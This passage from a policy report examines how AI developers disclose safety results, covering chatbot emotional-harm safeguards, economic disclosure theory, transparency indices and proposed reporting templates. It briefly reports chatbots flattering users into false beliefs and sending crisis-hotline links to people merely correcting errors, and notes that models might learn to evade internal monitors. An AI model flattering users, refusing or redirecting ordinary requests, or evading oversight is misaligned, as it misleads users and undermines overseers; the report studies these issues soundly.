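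**Referral to human help** is easier to test, because a tester can check whether the model offers it at the right moment. On one of the benchmarks in ImpactBench, models showed the desirable behaviours for suicide-risk conversations 67.1% of the time. Models can also offer referrals when nobody needs them. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who repeatedly received links to a crisis hotline while trying to correct ChatGPT's factual errors. Neither source shows how many people contact a crisis service after seeing the link, or whether it helps them.

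The argument for limits on minors is stronger than the argument for most rules that apply to a whole group. Xu and colleagues accept that thousands of ordinary conversations may teach a child what to expect from relationships, even if no single conversation looks dangerous. A system that responds only to warning signs would miss this. But age checks are imperfect, and limits that depend on them protect only the children they identify.

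The test results for teenagers are mixed. The models tested in ImpactBench were 2.7 percentage points better at avoiding undesirable behaviour with teenagers than with adults. On one metric, giving emotional support without encouraging dependence, they were 20 points worse with teenagers, a difference of six conversations out of 30 per age group. Across all the undesirable behaviours in the emotional-dependence benchmark, the difference between the age groups could easily be due to chance. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, but again gave no rates.

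*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines accounts of teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and disruption to school and social life. The paper recommends giving users control over what the chatbot remembers, setting limits on the relationship, and making it easy to disengage. Unlike a notice or a timer, these measures address the features that make a companion hard to leave, but they still need testing.

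**Reducing flattery** has better support, because researchers have linked flattery to changes in people's behaviour. Ifländer and colleagues cite work in which people who had talked to flattering systems were surer that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts. They also cite a mathematical model in which a system that always agrees can lead even a perfectly rational user to spiral into false beliefs, even if the user is warned. If this holds for real users, making the system less flattering will do more than warning them about flattery.

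Developers can reduce flattery, though sometimes with side effects. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less flattering than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming answers, while others found the praise irritating or feared that it fed delusions. The team found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the study can't show how common either view is. But it does show that developers need to distinguish acknowledging someone's feelings from agreeing with whatever that person believes.

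### What the developers' own tests show

Some large developers do test for emotional harm. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two new sets of tests, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health. Another model grades each answer, which passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid.

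Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that OpenAI's automated score for emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% with the update. The version already in use had therefore failed half of the emotional reliance tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it acknowledged that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, so the safeguard reached the public before OpenAI had adequate tests for it.

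The size of the improvement depends on who judges it. For severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, the automated score rose from 27% to 92%, so unwanted answers fell by almost 90%. OpenAI estimated that unwanted answers fell by 65% in mental health conversations in recent real traffic. Experts who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 39% fewer unwanted answers. The automated score shows the largest improvement, but the three figures are not directly comparable because they use different conversations and baselines.

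*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) gives another reason for caution about automated grading, because it shows that a good grade from a model or an expert may not match the user's experience. The paper describes Carebot, a support chatbot for young adults who care for someone else. Three well-being experts preferred the specially trained version to the alternatives, and an automatic judge rated its replies higher than the original model's in 85% of pairs. But many of the 90 young carers who tried it found the replies short and too practical, and thought the original model was more attuned to their feelings. That doesn't make the original model safer, since people may also like a chatbot that encourages dependence.

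Anthropic's tests concentrate on other parts of the problem. Its account of its work on users' well-being focused on conversations about suicide and self-harm and on reducing flattery. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, which may not help people who use the same models through other companies' products.

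These two developers now test their safeguards and publish results. The tests still measure what the model says, not what happens to the person using it, and a companion app may give the same model an affectionate personality that the model's developer never tested. It is much harder to establish whether the makers of such apps run good tests and keep them private, because that would take internal records or an admission from the company.

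Private results are a matter of public interest because so many people may be affected. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Several governments have begun to regulate emotional use of AI separately from their general disclosure laws. Ifländer and colleagues highlight China's 2026 interim measures on human-like AI services, which prohibit several practices. The measures also call for emotional boundaries and for preventing users from becoming overdependent on AI or replacing social contact with it. The EU AI Act requires that users be told when they are interacting with AI, but it mentions emotions explicitly only for systems that infer them from biometric data.

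California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. New York's law requires companies to tell both adults and children that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat the notice every three hours in a continuing conversation. Both laws rely on notices and timed reminders, the two safeguards with the weakest evidence of reducing attachment.

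The duties concerning suicide are more substantial. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and California's also requires them to publish it. Publication should make clear whether a company claims to have this safeguard, but it doesn't show how often the procedure fails.

From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also submit an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes how many crisis referrals they issued. This number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral and did not get one. It would also include unnecessary referrals, such as hotline links sent to people who were only correcting a chatbot's mistakes.

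## Why developers disclose some things and withhold others

A chatbot maker whose crisis referrals work well has a reason to publish its test results, and customers might then wonder why other makers publish nothing. Economists have studied such silence since the early 1980s, mainly in companies that know more about their finances than investors do. Their theory predicts that silence will be rare under certain conditions, but few of those conditions hold for AI safety.

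### When silence gives a company away

Suppose each company in a market knows the quality of its own product, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A company can publish its true quality for free or say nothing. Buyers value a silent company at the average quality of all the silent ones.

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers see a score only if the company publishes it. If every company stayed silent, buyers would value each at 50, so those above 50 would gain by publishing. Once they did, the average among the silent companies would fall to 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that it leads to full disclosure if companies can prove any true claim, as *Disclosure Games with Large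 Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts.

The argument also requires that publishing costs nothing, and that buyers know each company has a result and treat silence as a bad sign.

### What a disclosure cost changes

Now suppose that publishing costs each company 20 on the same scale, perhaps because it must pay for an audit or because competitors learn something useful. Robert Verrecchia analysed disclosure costs in 1983, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the condition for a company exactly at the cutoff, which does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent. If its quality is *x*, publishing leaves it with *x* − 20, while staying silent gives it *x*/2, the average quality of all companies between 0 and *x*.

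*x* − 20 = *x*/2, so *x* = 40

In this example, publishing costs a company 20. Companies with a quality below 40 stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 20. A company with a quality of 30 is better than buyers think, but it stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 10. A company with a quality of 60 publishes and keeps 40.

In this example the cutoff is twice the cost, so even a modest cost keeps many companies from publishing, and at a cost of 50 or more nobody publishes. The average valuation stays at 50 with disclosure, because good companies gain only what silent ones lose. Since 60% of companies pay 20 each, the average company ends up 12 worse off than if nobody could publish. Companies that don't yet know how they will score would therefore prefer no disclosure, although buyers and the public might not.

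### When nobody knows whether a company ran the test

Companies may also withhold results that would cost nothing to publish and wouldn't help a competitor. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. In the better-known one, some companies have no information and can't prove it.

Suppose half the companies in the example never tested their product. Their average quality is 50, and buyers can't distinguish them from companies hiding a bad result. Solving Dye's condition gives a cutoff of about 41, so companies with results below 41 stay silent, and buyers value every silent company at 41. If only one company in ten hadn't tested, the cutoff would drop to about 24.

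The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If cost is the problem, cheaper audits would help. If companies are withholding poor results and letting others assume they never ran the tests, a rule requiring each company to state which tests it ran would expose them, even if it didn't have to publish the scores.

Readers of a system card often know that the developer ran tests but not how many. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, unravelling also fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the developer has. Suppose Larkfield, an invented company that makes an AI travel agent, ran five independent tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100, and published only the best. Without stating anything false, the card would report a score that averages about 83, compared with 50 for a single test.

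A company can also avoid having a bad result by not testing. Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing is costly. If a developer tests too little for a dangerous capability, even the developer won't know whether the model has that capability.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine the theories by assuming that each company has a disclosure cost that outsiders have to guess. A company with no results behaves as if its cost were infinite, and a company that faces a penalty for silence may have a negative cost. They also show that a cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure. If a few companies are disastrously bad, buyers may think so little of silent companies that disclosing is worth the cost. For AI, this would require buyers to count possible disasters against a product, including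 disasters that mostly harm other people.

### Which assumptions fail for AI safety

Many buyers don't treat silence about safety as bad news. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that unravelling is often incomplete and that AI suppliers can advertise good benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. It compares this to food, where makers of healthy products volunteer nutrition labels and makers of unhealthy ones often don't. Someone choosing a chatbot may care about how well it writes and never ask whether it could help a stranger commit fraud. A good score on fraud prevention then earns the company little, so even a small cost of publishing may be enough to stop the company from releasing it.

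The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good. A test showing that a model can break into computers worries governments but may impress investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described this problem in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had just both warned about its Astra model and advertised it by announcing that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest capabilities in that area.

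Developers may also withhold safety warnings because competitors will read them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies disclosure theory to a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its model. A public warning lets defenders prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead. The competitor may then speed up its own research, which raises the risk of an accident. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

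In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. Paying laboratories much more to report raises the shares that publish to 33% and 50%. But the competitor then speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

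A confidential channel to defenders works better in the model. When Ding adds one to the first example, 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others report in public or in private, and the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, so they show how the incentives could work but not how large the effects are.

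There is less evidence from real companies. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted cybersecurity access. Ding says public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, though a rumour of progress is different from a safety warning.

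### What the Transparency Index patterns suggest

If buyers' questions drive disclosure, companies with demanding buyers should disclose more. The 2025 Transparency Index fits this prediction. The averages below are calculated from its published scores.

| Main customers | Companies | Average total, out of 100 | Points for risks, out of 5 | Points for model safeguards, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
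| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Businesses and consumers | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 | 0.5 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants assurances about training data, risk tests and safeguards. IBM uses trust as a selling point for its models.

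Some of the difference may come from who wrote the reports. All four companies that sell mainly to businesses wrote their own for the Index, which tends to raise a score, while only three of the other nine did. Those three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 36, so writing a report can't explain the whole difference. But Amazon, with 39, scored slightly below Google, and without Amazon the pattern is based on only three companies.

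One company that declined to take part said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers, though the scores suggest the opposite. Another said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and a third said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues don't name the companies. None of the three reasons concerns dangerous information or trade secrets, but companies may not give their real reasons to people who are about to grade them.

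The Index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI. All five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The simple theory doesn't predict this because it only allows companies to publish or say nothing, while real companies can publish just enough to avoid standing out.

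Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta's marks matched those of each of the other four members on fewer than 70. A shared interest in looking respectable would explain similar totals without any agreement. With only five companies, chance might also explain them.

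Forum members disclose less than other companies about how they build their models and slightly more about what happens after release. One would expect this from rich companies guarding trade secrets, since they can afford to write detailed policies that reveal little to competitors.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything the Index covers and stay in business, but other companies might lose more by disclosing as much. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company spending far more to stay ahead may have more valuable secrets. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

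### Reasons to withhold, and the replies

The strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. A full account of how a model was tested for knowledge of biological weapons could include questions and answers that help someone build one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) accepts that this concern may keep developers from publishing example questions. It recommends that they report as much as they safely can and give the full details to an independent third party. But fear of misuse doesn't explain why developers leave out harmless details that the paper also suggests reporting, such as the number of questions in a test and how human experts scored on it.

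Developers may need to withhold information only until defenders have caught up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models attackers and defenders who both use AI, and finds that a temporary gap in capability works better than immediate public release. It assumes that software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. The model is more about access to AI systems than access to test results, and its capability estimates come from a panel of language models. Still, it supports setting an end date for secrecy.

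Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding safety results than for withholding training methods. A competitor could learn a lot from a recipe for training data but much less from how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The exception is the kind of result Ding studies, in which evidence of danger also reveals progress. Developers also cite security more broadly than they need to. Anthropic and Google both gave it as a reason for leaving some Index questions unanswered, yet both described how they protect their model weights.

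Legal risk affects safety reporting more directly. Wan and colleagues argue that publishing risks could make lawsuits from injured customers more likely, while publishing capability results helps sales. Copyright cases give companies a similar reason to say little about training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Legal risk can also encourage disclosure. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court.

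Reports also take staff time, as the company that was too busy to take part in the Index pointed out. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use. Companies would still have to check it, remove sensitive parts and get approval from lawyers, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. But if staff time were the main obstacle, the Forum's wealthy members should be near the top of the Index, and they are in the middle.

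Redaction addresses several of these concerns, because a company can remove the dangerous paragraph and publish the rest. It can also share more detail with some audiences than with others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave companies' promises to share test results scores ranging from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, having committed to share summaries with the public and information with government bodies and its own board. Microsoft, at 64%, seemed to share substantial detail about its safeguards with the Forum.

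Google DeepMind scored 43% because it only "aimed" to inform governments about certain serious risks and did not commit to publishing results. Google has since published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, so a company can do more than it promised. A promise matters most when the results are bad, because a company that hasn't promised to publish them can withhold them after seeing them.

When a developer discloses information only to a limited audience, nobody else can tell whether the recipients acted on it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because journalists, researchers and civil society can use the information. They also warn of "transparency washing" and recommend planning how people will analyse disclosed information and base decisions on it.

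### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced most of these considerations when unreleased models helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies made the discoveries separately. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

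The statement says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It urges a faster move to those standards, and both companies plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. The statement doesn't name the affected methods. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

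The case for withholding the techniques is strong, because organisations need months or years to replace cryptography, while an attacker could use a published method at once. The public also learned what to replace the old systems with, which is the most useful safety information.

Withholding the dates is harder to justify on these grounds. Publishing them might help a competitor or a hostile government estimate how quickly a model can find such flaws. But outsiders need the dates to judge whether the companies reported "promptly", and without them must, for now, take the companies' word for it. An official with access to the full record could check this without publishing anything an attacker could use.

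Anthropic did publish less dangerous findings. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so defenders had nothing to replace urgently. This contrast suggests that Anthropic withheld the earlier results because they were dangerous, not because it routinely withholds cryptographic results.

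Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets by the time the statement appeared. People who know that a serious weakness exists but not which systems it affects may assume the worst.

### What would prove safety-washing

Critics sometimes call it safety-washing when developers publish many capability results and few safety results. In the narrow sense, the term means that a company gives a reassuring impression while holding evidence against it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) defines it more broadly, to also include disclosing information or satisfying formal metrics that do little to make a company's systems safer. A company can do this without hiding a bad result or intending to mislead.

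To prove that a company knowingly misled the public, a critic would need to show that it had a relevant bad result, that it published something more reassuring, and that the people responsible knew about both. Such evidence usually comes from internal records, former staff or a court case. An outsider who repeats a test and gets a worse score has shown that the published figure is unreliable, but the company may have made an honest mistake or tested a different version of the model.

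Direct evidence about capability results has occasionally emerged. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Without an insider's account, readers would have had trouble distinguishing this from ordinary variation between tests.

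So far, statistical evidence of a wider problem is lacking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with those on benchmarks they don't. It found no statistically significant sign that developers were optimising for certain benchmarks or reporting scores strategically. The comparison was crude, since it counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it. It also covered capabilities rather than safety, and developers publish too few results on the same safety benchmarks for a similar check.

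The same pattern can have innocent causes. Capability tests have established formats, but a company that wants to measure emotional dependence may first have to invent a test. A small developer may never have tested for a risk, or may have left the results in a document that few people read. In the worked example, the company with a quality of 30 deceives nobody by staying silent, since it does so because publishing costs too much. Buyers are still right to think less of silent companies, whose average quality in that example is 20.

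Each explanation implies a different pattern of disclosure. A company worried about misuse would publish harmless details and withhold dangerous ones. A company that lacked only staff time would publish more if someone else offered to prepare the report. Selective reporting would appear as a gap between the tests a company ran and those it published, but outsiders can't see that gap. Ding proposes requiring companies to give confidential logs of all evaluations to an oversight body or an independent evaluator, which would compare them with the companies' voluntary public warnings. If the logs also covered ordinary safety tests, they would show whether Larkfield ran one test or published the best of five.

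## Reporting templates proposed by researchers, industry and governments

A reporting template has fixed questions, so the public can see which ones a developer left blank. This gives the public part of what a confidential log would give an overseer. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several templates since early 2025. All are voluntary, although some overlap with forms that laws now require.

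The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched the broadest template, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in February 2025 at the request of the G7 governments. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, published draft disclosure recommendations in 2026. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the recommendations as a way to help companies decide what to say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports.

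Researchers have proposed four more templates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) records who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers scattered test results into one record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that companies use in-house.

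| Template | Who fills it in | What it asks for | Who reads it | How often | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework, run by the OECD | Model developers, application developers and deployers | Risk management practices | The public | At least yearly | The OECD, for completeness only |
| Partnership on AI's draft | Companies that build or use AI | Impacts, risks and opportunities that matter to readers | Investors and other readers of company reports | With the company's regular reports | Whoever checks those reports |
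| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Developers and evaluators | How they ran and interpreted a chemical or biological test | Outside experts | With each model report | Any reader, using the scoring guide |
| Audit cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Whoever carried out the evaluation | The evaluators, their methods, access and independence | Anyone relying on the evaluation | With each evaluation | Nobody by default, but the card must describe any review |
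| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Mostly software | Details of the model, the benchmark and the test run | Researchers and policymakers | Continuously | Software that flags gaps and conflicting scores |
| Internal-deployment disclosures, by Charnock and colleagues | Developers of the most advanced models | Capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance | The public, with more detail for regulators and evaluators | Every 90 days, or sooner after a big change | Nobody yet |

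### What a Hiroshima report can show

The Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire about how an organisation manages risk in general. Its questions follow the 11 actions in a code of conduct that came out of Japan's 2023 G7 presidency, and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. An organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the full report.

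OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered everything and has provided working links. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance" of a report. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting differently from what it reported, but its routine checks would not reveal either. A company with poor practices could therefore stay on the list for years if its report is well written. The OECD warns that a listing is not an endorsement or certification.

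Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the developers that pledged to take part in the first round, according to the CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, and the round eventually produced 25. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* says participants found the exercise useful internally. This may be the main benefit for a small company whose report few outsiders read.

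The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026. The new version lets model developers, application developers and deployers focus on the questions that apply to them, and it takes account of AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the launch list, though they can still submit reports. The number of reports submitted by 1 September, the deadline for the OECD's next review, would be a better measure of adoption than the number of promises.

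### One test result on the STREAM form

STREAM covers only one kind of test, with 28 criteria for reporting it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they supply a three-page form for developers to copy. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer answers one set of questions if people graded the test and another if a model did.

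The developer can withhold answers that are too dangerous to publish and instead include a statement from an independent body that has seen them, so that readers don't have to take the omission on trust. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a poor test would score well if it were fully described.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the criteria to three model reports from spring 2025. One of them, OpenAI's report on o3, included a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting. The table fills in seven of STREAM's fields for that result.

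| Category | Field | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | An example question and answer | Blank |
| Test construction | Type of question | Multiple choice with one correct answer |
| Elicitation | Everything the testers did to get the model's best performance | Not given in full |
| Performance | Score | 59%, the same as the older model o1 |
| Performance | Margin of error | No labelled confidence interval |
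| Baseline | How human experts scored | Given |
| Interpretation | What result would have proved the conclusion wrong | No concrete condition |

In the three reports, developers usually say what kind of test they ran and what the model scored, but seldom what evidence would have changed their conclusions.

The type of question mattered a good deal. A reader of the o3 report would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between models. OpenAI could not have compared the two versions, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the report. But a reader who knew the question format could have suspected that the test was too easy to show a difference.

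Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a more serious gap because it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When the researchers added human scores from other sources, they found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did.

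Sixteen of the 23 applicable criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one of the three reports. The best-documented single tests met only 11 of 20 criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had disclosed, which weakens the argument that it was too burdensome or too dangerous to disclose. All three reports predate STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure how far developers have adopted it.

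### Cards for evaluations and audits

Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have rarely adopted new reporting forms, partly because the forms repeat work already done for model and system cards. Their Evaluation Cards avoid this by using software to fill in most of the record from existing databases. The cards cover 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

Each score in the record has a full path showing what was measured. For instance, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" could come from several different tests. The path shows that it is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 version, in a set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis.

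Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The databases may have missed some settings that were disclosed, such as those mentioned deep in a long system card. Documentation of the benchmarks themselves was also incomplete, with a median of 10.7% of the fields filled in.

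Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases, which is a reason for caution about the many scores that nobody has repeated. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler format, a short summary to accompany a model's test results, but it is still preliminary.

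Audit cards add information about the circumstances of the evaluation. The evaluators state their assumptions, limitations and reasons for their choices, and answer questions on six subjects: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how independent they were, and who reviewed the work. They can put the answers in a section of a system card instead of a separate document.

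Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, giving each between 0 and 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how evaluators got the job and who paid them. METR's section on Mythos 5.1 would score higher on both, because METR stated how long it had access and disclosed that it took no payment. Practice also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no standard form.

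### What companies should say about models they use in-house

Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment broadly, to cover any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes its own AI research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. The broader definition is sensible because a flawed model that helps build its successor can do damage whether or not the public can use it.

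Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions in four categories. The table lists the main questions, with the objections they expect and the compromises they suggest.

| Category | Main questions | Likely objection | Suggested compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do in-house models differ from public ones? How do they score on tests relevant to AI research? What share of the computing power for running models inside the company do they use? | Competitors may learn the company's strategy and speed up | Publish after a short delay, or give only summary figures |
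| Usage | What tasks do the models do? How long do they work without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Answers may reveal valuable methods or attract criticism | Describe the tasks broadly in public and the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards apply, such as monitoring or human approval? How has the company tried to defeat them? How do the models score on misalignment tests? | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish how the company trains models to behave, and share details of monitoring securely |
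| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? What will it do if a model behaves worryingly? | Answers may expose weak internal processes | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

The proposal's usage questions are the hardest to answer vaguely. A company would have to say whether its models run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of their changes to the training process an expert looks at. If it were asked only whether people oversee its models, it could just say yes.

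The question about defeating safeguards matters because an untested monitor may have weaknesses that its owners don't know about. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

They prefer regular standalone reports to a section in each system card, since internal use continues between releases and may be unrelated to the model being released. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. If that use changed often, companies could be tempted to rush their reports. One remedy they discuss is to let the length of each report depend on how much the risk has changed, so that a company could briefly confirm the last report if little had changed that quarter.

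For companies that find 15 questions too many, Charnock and colleagues pick out four:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of in-house models differ from those of public ones
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

They chose these items partly because reporting them would cost companies little, and some cover information that companies already have to give regulators. The list is therefore easy to adopt, but it leaves out some of the most revealing questions. For example, a company could list all its safeguards without saying whether it had ever tried to defeat them.

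Charnock and colleagues worry that developers could treat any proposed standard "as a ceiling rather than a floor". The worry is realistic, given the signs in the Transparency Index that large developers disclose just enough to avoid standing out. Charnock and colleagues respond by emphasising that their list is incomplete and that others should improve it. That is unlikely to persuade a company that wants to do the minimum to disclose more, and a short list of priorities makes the minimum easier to find. Still, most companies now publish so little about internal use that meeting even a minimal standard would be an improvement.

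The proposal's main weakness is that a company could understate how much freedom its models have and nobody outside would know. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead because the reports form a written record that regulators can use later. But a false record only puts the company at risk if contrary evidence comes out, and when models are used internally, the company holds most of that evidence. Charnock and colleagues accept that their proposal needs to be accompanied by stronger outside oversight.

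### Developers' own proposals

Developers have also proposed what the industry should disclose. In July 2025 Anthropic put forward a transparency framework under which the largest developers would publish their safety frameworks and release system cards with new models. Companies would decide much of what those documents contained.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more specific and proposes three measures: the share of a company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The measures overlap with several of Charnock and colleagues' questions, so at least one large developer thinks it can answer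 some of them publicly.

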